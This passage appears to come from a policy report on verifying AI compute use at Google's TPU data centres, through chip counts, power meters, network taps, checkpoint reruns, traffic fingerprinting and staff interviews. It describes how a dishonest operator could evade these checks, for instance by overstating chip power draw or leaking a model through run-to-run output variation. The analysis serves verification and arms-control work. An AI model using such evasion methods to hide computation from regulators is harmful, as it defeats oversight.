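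Foreign governments have less reason to object to features that only provide evidence than to ones that control chips, but they may still object. In the case of the H20, China complained about tracking as well as remote shutdown, and location verification can be used for tracking even though it only provides evidence. A foreign government could also reasonably suspect that evidence features will lead to control, since a later firmware update might add a licence check to the same chips. The holder of the evidence key could not install that update, but the designer could, and the designer's government might order it to. Metering an American company's chips for an American regulator raises the fewest sovereignty concerns, because no other state gains access.

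Evidence-only keys give weaker assurance, since Google could load new firmware without asking anyone. If the chip reported its firmware accurately, the regulator would notice an unfamiliar fingerprint in the next report and could treat the figures as unconfirmed until it had examined the new version. At 55 updates a year, a new version would arrive about every six and a half days. If each review took ten days, the regulator would never finish examining a version while it was still running. It could still check the figures for a three-month training run, but only after the chips had done the work.

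## Could monitoring the data centre replace features on the chip?

A regulator that cannot examine firmware as fast as Google replaces it could monitor the TPUs from outside instead of relying on the firmware. It could use power meters, cameras and network taps that it supplies or that both sides have vetted. These monitors could not stop a chip or delay a security fix, and Google would keep its firmware signing key. But the regulator would have to infer what the chips are doing from their power use, network traffic and results, which is less precise than reading a trustworthy counter on the chip.

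### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers:

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Reports that the chips sign | The designer may be untrustworthy, and replacing insecure chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | The best places to tap are hard to reach, and analysing the data is an unsolved problem |
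| Analogue sensors | Power draw and other physical readings, combined with re-running declared work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Employees who give a violation away | Depends on how well they lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for other countries to check |

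A fully developed layer would answer four questions by itself: whether the declared work took place as described, whether the declared models obey the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether the prover has other data centres that it hasn't declared. A cheating prover will look for the weakest check, so a precise meter in a declared data centre is of little use if nobody searches for undeclared ones.

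Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The layers are less independent for an in-house chip, because a designer who gave a false figure for the chip's speed would mislead both a regulator who relies on the chip's own reports and one who relies on a power meter.

### Counting the chips

Counting chips requires no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Baker and colleagues would also borrow a practice from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms.

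A fleet of 20,000 chips in racks of 64 fills 313 racks. A team that spent ten minutes on each rack would inspect them all in about seven working days. The chips would not have to sign anything, so Google's control of their identity keys would not matter. Like the auditor's count in the earlier example, the inspection would expose the hypothetical company's 8,000 unregistered chips, provided they were in the same building as the other 12,000.

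Monitoring a data centre would miss any chips the company kept elsewhere. *Mechanisms* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Several clusters of about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. But hiding a data centre creates witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss but which only a few companies know how to build.

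### Reading the power meter

Suppose the company declares 20,000 chips and states that each draws 1 kilowatt. At full load they should draw 20 megawatts, but the regulator's meter shows 24 megawatts. The extra 4 megawatts has at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Undeclared chips share the supply | 24,000 chips × 1 kW = 24 MW |
| Each chip draws more than its designer stated | 20,000 chips × 1.2 kW = 24 MW |
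| Cooling or ordinary servers share the meter | 20,000 chips × 1 kW + 4 MW = 24 MW |

The regulator can account for the other equipment by metering each server separately, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and by checking for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. To choose between the remaining explanations, it has to know whether the stated 1 kilowatt is correct.

To avoid a gap between expected and measured power, a dishonest designer would overstate each chip's draw from the start, at 1.2 kilowatts. The regulator would then expect and measure 24 megawatts, so the power check would pass, and only a physical count would find the 4,000 undeclared chips running on the same supply. Over 87 days, at 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would perform 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold.

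Thousands of Nvidia's customers can put a meter on the GPUs they buy, so they would soon discover a false power figure. Someone who rents a TPU cannot reach its power cable, so Google might be the only source for the TPU's power figure.

An inspector could test the figure by shutting down one rack. The reading should fall by 64 kilowatts if each chip draws 1 kilowatt, and by about 77 if each draws 1.2. Firmware affects how much power a chip uses, though, so a designer could make the chips draw extra power whenever it expected a test. Choosing the rack at random and giving no notice would make this harder, but Google would object to sudden shutdowns during a training run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the power readings against the size of the cooling system and the heat leaving the building, since a chip turns almost all its electricity into heat. That would confirm the total power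 use but not how many chips accounted for it.

### From electricity to operations

Even an accurate meter is a poor guide to how much a chip has computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation uses, and P₀ is the power that goes on everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The meter measures only P. If r were a fixed property of the chip, the regulator could subtract P₀ and divide. But r depends on the type of arithmetic, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored, and the operator controls all of these.

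This uncertainty leaves room for undeclared work. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt and performs 10^15 operations a second uses about 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. Suppose the regulator knows only that the declared work uses between 0.8 and 1 picojoule per operation. If the company declares 0.9 × 10^26 operations, up to 1.8 × 10^13 joules could have gone to other work. That is enough energy for another 2.25 × 10^25 operations at 0.8 picojoules each, though the chips would also need enough time left over from the declared work to run them.

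Kimpson and colleagues measured the ranges on Nvidia A100 GPUs and calculated the most hidden work that could be consistent with a power reading, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared type of arithmetic. In the worst case the share was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because chips perform some types of arithmetic faster than others. They also found a working schedule that hid at least 0.41. When the regulator could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059.

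The hypothetical fleet has a capacity of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and 0.41 of that would be about 6 × 10^25. That is the amount the company left out of its reports, so a power meter by itself might not have caught it. A share of 0.059 would be about 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. Results on a TPU could be better or worse, and the regulator would have to measure the ranges on chips that Google provides. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

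### Recognising training from its power signature

Power readings are more useful for telling what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, a chip alternates between calculating and exchanging data, which creates a rhythm in its power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a verifier who looks for this rhythm at a whole facility's meter, which measures the AI load plus a constant overhead. In its example, training makes the facility's power use rise and fall about once a second, while inference (running a finished model) does not.

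Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but in April 2026 he knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since reported one for a single Nvidia H200. The verifier's own current probe recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Software learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught nearly all the hidden training, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

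The model in the test was small, and the operator did not adapt its behaviour to the detector. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson shows that if the operator runs forbidden training during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training entirely. For a TPU, the regulator would make the recording in Google's building while Google's scheduling program assigned the jobs. Somebody independent would have to confirm what the chips were doing during the recording.

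The method would suit an agreement that allows inference on certain chips and bans training. It would help less with a limit on the size of training runs, because the signature shows that a chip is training but not which model it is training or how many operations it has performed.

### Re-running samples of the declared work

To find out whether the declared work took place, the regulator can repeat part of it. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training, so the check could work as follows:

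1. The company declares its training code, its data and the random numbers it used, and hands over fingerprints of all the checkpoints.
2. The regulator picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. A cluster that both sides trust loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeats the training up to the later one.
4. The regulator compares the result with the checkpoint that the company declared.

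As with opening chips, if 5% of the segments are false, 59 random samples will probably include at least one. For a run with 1,000 segments, checking 59 means redoing 5.9% of the training. If the original run used 20,000 chips, a trusted cluster of about 1,180 similar chips would take the same 87 days to redo that share. At $30,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost about $35 million, although one cluster could serve several developers.

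A match shows that the declared code turns one checkpoint into the next, but not that the company trained the model this way. Someone might fake records that pass the comparison. Baker and colleagues would add tests, such as requiring the model's starting values and the order of its training data to be verifiably random. That requirement doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes, which includes much reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that nobody can rule out new ways of faking the records.

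Re-running declared work does not reveal work that the company did not declare, so it has to be combined with a count of the chips and an estimate of how long the declared work should have kept them busy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly combines continuous on-site checks of chip use with declarations of the work and reruns to confirm them. It says that monitoring from the edge of a site would provide only "some clues".

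### Tapping the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and network taps would copy some of it. The taps would also record the kernels, the small programs that tell an accelerator what to calculate. The regulator could then re-run a sample of the kernels on trusted equipment and look for traffic that the declared work doesn't explain.

A tap would capture the most information beside each accelerator, where everything that enters and leaves would pass through it. But those links carry around a terabyte a second and often use proprietary equipment that the designer would have to modify. Links between servers are slower, at about 100 gigabytes a second, and easier to reach, but they carry less of the traffic. Even there, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the company must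 also share the keys or leave encryption off. The last step is to prove from the samples that only the declared program ran, which Baker and colleagues describe as unsolved.

A regulator could also limit the network instead of monitoring it. *Mechanisms* suggests groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' text questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. This would work for a ban on large runs, but not for metering Google's training, which needs thousands of TPUs to work closely together.

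### Fingerprinting all the traffic of a cluster

Tapping every internal link is difficult, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose guarding the way in and out. Their device would sit on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. They set four requirements for it:

- it must capture all the traffic in both directions;
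- the company must not be able to hide messages in the traffic, and the regulator must not be able to extract the company's secrets;
- it must suit existing data centres with 100,000 accelerators or more;
- it must add little delay while handling millions of packets (small parcels of data) every second.

The device would work in these steps:

1. Each side brings its own random number generator. Both commit to a list of numbers, reveal them and combine them, so neither side can choose the result.
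2. A component called an active warden rewrites the parts of each packet's address label that a sender could choose freely, using the shared random numbers. It also releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Neither the labels nor the timing can then easily carry a hidden message.
3. A separate processor calculates a fingerprint of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the fingerprints to the regulator.
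4. The company keeps the original data.
5. Later, the regulator picks fingerprints at random. The company sends the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same fingerprint.

Both sides can watch the device through passive optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre to a second receiver. The company can confirm that only fingerprints reach the regulator, and the regulator can confirm that the warden used the agreed random numbers. Neither has to trust a processor that the other side built, because each can compare the actual output with the expected output. This avoids searching a chip for hidden functions, which is the hardest part of inspecting a TPU.

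Like a transparency log, the fingerprints would also stop Google from rewriting its records later. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if one record in 1,000 were false.

They have not built the device, only simulated it in Python. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built wardens that work at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades. A demonstration is estimated to take a small team of engineers a few months, with parts costing less than their labour.

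Storage would be affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that output 200 million tokens (word fragments) a second would produce about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Hard drives to hold this would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The estimate covers a service that answers users' questions. A training run spread over two sites would send much more data through the device. A single 100-gigabit link in constant use carries about 94 petabytes in 87 days, and the company would have to store all of it to answer the challenges.

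The design has larger gaps too. It does not limit hidden messages coming into the data centre, and it assumes that guards and inspectors can rule out every other connection, including radio signals. Model outputs also vary slightly when a chip repeats the same work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a dishonest operator of 200,000 GPUs could use this variation to send out about 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out in under three days.

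The most important limitation for metering is that the device makes the results of hidden work hard to remove but does not detect the work itself. A developer might not need to remove much, because a secretly trained model could stay in the building and send out short answers to the developer's researchers. Cankaya and colleagues recognise this risk and would rely on other checks of how busy the chips were.

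### What is different about TPUs

TPUs exchange data over Google's own links, whereas most research on network taps is about Nvidia's. Only Google could easily add a tap beside each chip, and the regulator would need Google's documentation to interpret the tap's recordings. In recent TPU generations, the links between racks use optical fibre, so a passive splitter could probably copy the signal without any change to the TPU. The links inside a rack would be harder to reach.

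Google also writes the compiler that turns a model into instructions for the TPU. This affects the estimate of how long the declared work should have taken. The hypothetical fleet has 41.8 million chip-hours available (20,000 chips × 87 days × 24 hours), and the company declares 0.9 × 10^26 operations. The regulator has to assume how much of a chip's top speed the software can use:

| Assumed share of top speed | Chip-hours that the declared work explains | Left unexplained |
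|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41.7 million | Almost nothing |
| 75% | 33.3 million | 8.4 million, equal to 4,000 chips for the whole period |

According to Baker and colleagues, the share can range from under 1% to about 90%, and large training runs commonly reach around 50%. The company would have a reason to claim a low share. For GPUs, a regulator could check the claim against what many independent teams have achieved. For TPUs, it could ask companies that rent them, such as Anthropic, but those companies couldn't help with a chip that Google has never rented out.

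If the trusted cluster that re-runs TPU work contains TPUs, Google has supplied the equipment used to check its own work, and a hidden function could be in both sets of chips. If the cluster contains other chips, Google has to translate its code for them. Imitating a TPU in software would avoid both problems, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it would take about 10,000 times as much work as the original computation. At that rate, one second of one chip's work would take nearly three hours.

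One advantage of TPUs is that they have long been able to repeat a calculation exactly. GPUs often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding and gives slightly different answers. Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic equipment. A regulator could therefore require a rerun on TPUs to match the original exactly, which would make cheating harder and should also reduce the main leak in the fingerprinting design.

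### Other work, secrets and cost

AI chips can also run weather models, physics simulations and drug searches, and a company could label forbidden training as one of these. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could move non-AI work to ordinary processors, or that the regulator could check it with methods specific to it, such as re-running part of a simulation from a saved state. They also propose checking whether the company's claims are plausible, since an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather forecasts would attract suspicion.

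A facility-wide meter works best when the overhead is constant, but Google's sites also serve searches and videos, so their load rises and falls with user demand. The regulator would need meters on the TPU racks, 313 for the hypothetical fleet. One sensor per chip would reduce the errors but would require 20,000 devices, or millions if the rule covered every AI chip in the world.

Re-running work exposes the company's most valuable information, including its models, code and training data. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster with two layers of security. The regulator supplies and operates the machines in the inner room. The company controls the outer room, where it blocks cables and radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. Inspectors might learn only whether a sample matched. The regulator would have to accept searches by the company it was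 inspecting, and the company would have to let its models run on the regulator's machines.

Repeating inference also requires the users' original questions, which may contain medical or government secrets. The company could delete the questions after a few days, or large customers could keep their own records and hand them over when the regulator asked. Small customers might be exempt. Each of these measures would protect privacy but leave the regulator with less to check.

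### The monitors have keys too

A meter that reports over a network needs a signing key, so the regulator faces the same custody questions as with a TPU, but the device is much simpler. Google does not have to design it, make it or sign its firmware. Many companies make electricity meters, so the regulator could buy them from a supplier that both sides accept and take some apart.

| Monitor | What somebody has to protect | Who could supply it | What goes wrong if it fails |
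|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or power meter | A signing key | A manufacturer that both sides accept | False readings look genuine |
| Network tap | A signing key and any keys that unlock the traffic | The regulator, with the company's approval | The company's secrets leak, or samples disappear |
| Traffic fingerprinting device | Random numbers from each side | Each side supplies the parts that it relies on | Hidden messages could pass in the traffic |
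| Trusted cluster | The company's models and data | The regulator supplies the machines and the company guards the exits | Somebody steals a model, or a false result passes |

Each meter could generate its own signing key after both sides had sealed it, as with the seismic sensors for a test ban. Inspectors could also avoid remote signing by reading the meters on site alongside the company's staff, as the IAEA does with much of its equipment. They would then need to visit the 313 meters regularly, but the meters would have no internet connection that a spy could use.

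Google would still have reason to worry about what else the devices could do, such as a tap stealing data or a device on the power supply interrupting the power. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, published designs that are the same for every country, and letting the company scan the devices and watch them being made. The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG proposals is a more ambitious device of this kind, and it is harder to vet because it has to interpret the accelerator's work.

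Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as deployable now, but only for detecting large clusters, not for counting operations exactly. Baker and colleagues conclude that off-chip monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share becomes more dangerous over time, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. A trustworthy count from the chip would be more precise, so off-chip monitoring could not fully replace it, but monitoring could show whether the chip's total was plausible.

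### Asking the staff

Whistleblowing and staff interviews don't depend on a key, and the chip's designer can't build a bypass into them. A 2024 paper listed 1,254 contributors to Google's Gemini models, and the builders and technicians at Google's data centres are also potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the regulator, for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out by going. There, each could privately compare the company's declarations with what they knew of their own work, and an engineer who had helped train an undeclared model would notice that it was missing. The questions would stay within limits agreed with the company, and the regulator would reward only people whose claims it had confirmed. It could also interview staff who did not want to report anything and look for contradictions in their accounts.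 But a company can restrict a secret to a few loyal people, and Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests went unreported for about six years. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to be in a position to notice violations as AI systems take over more of the engineering.
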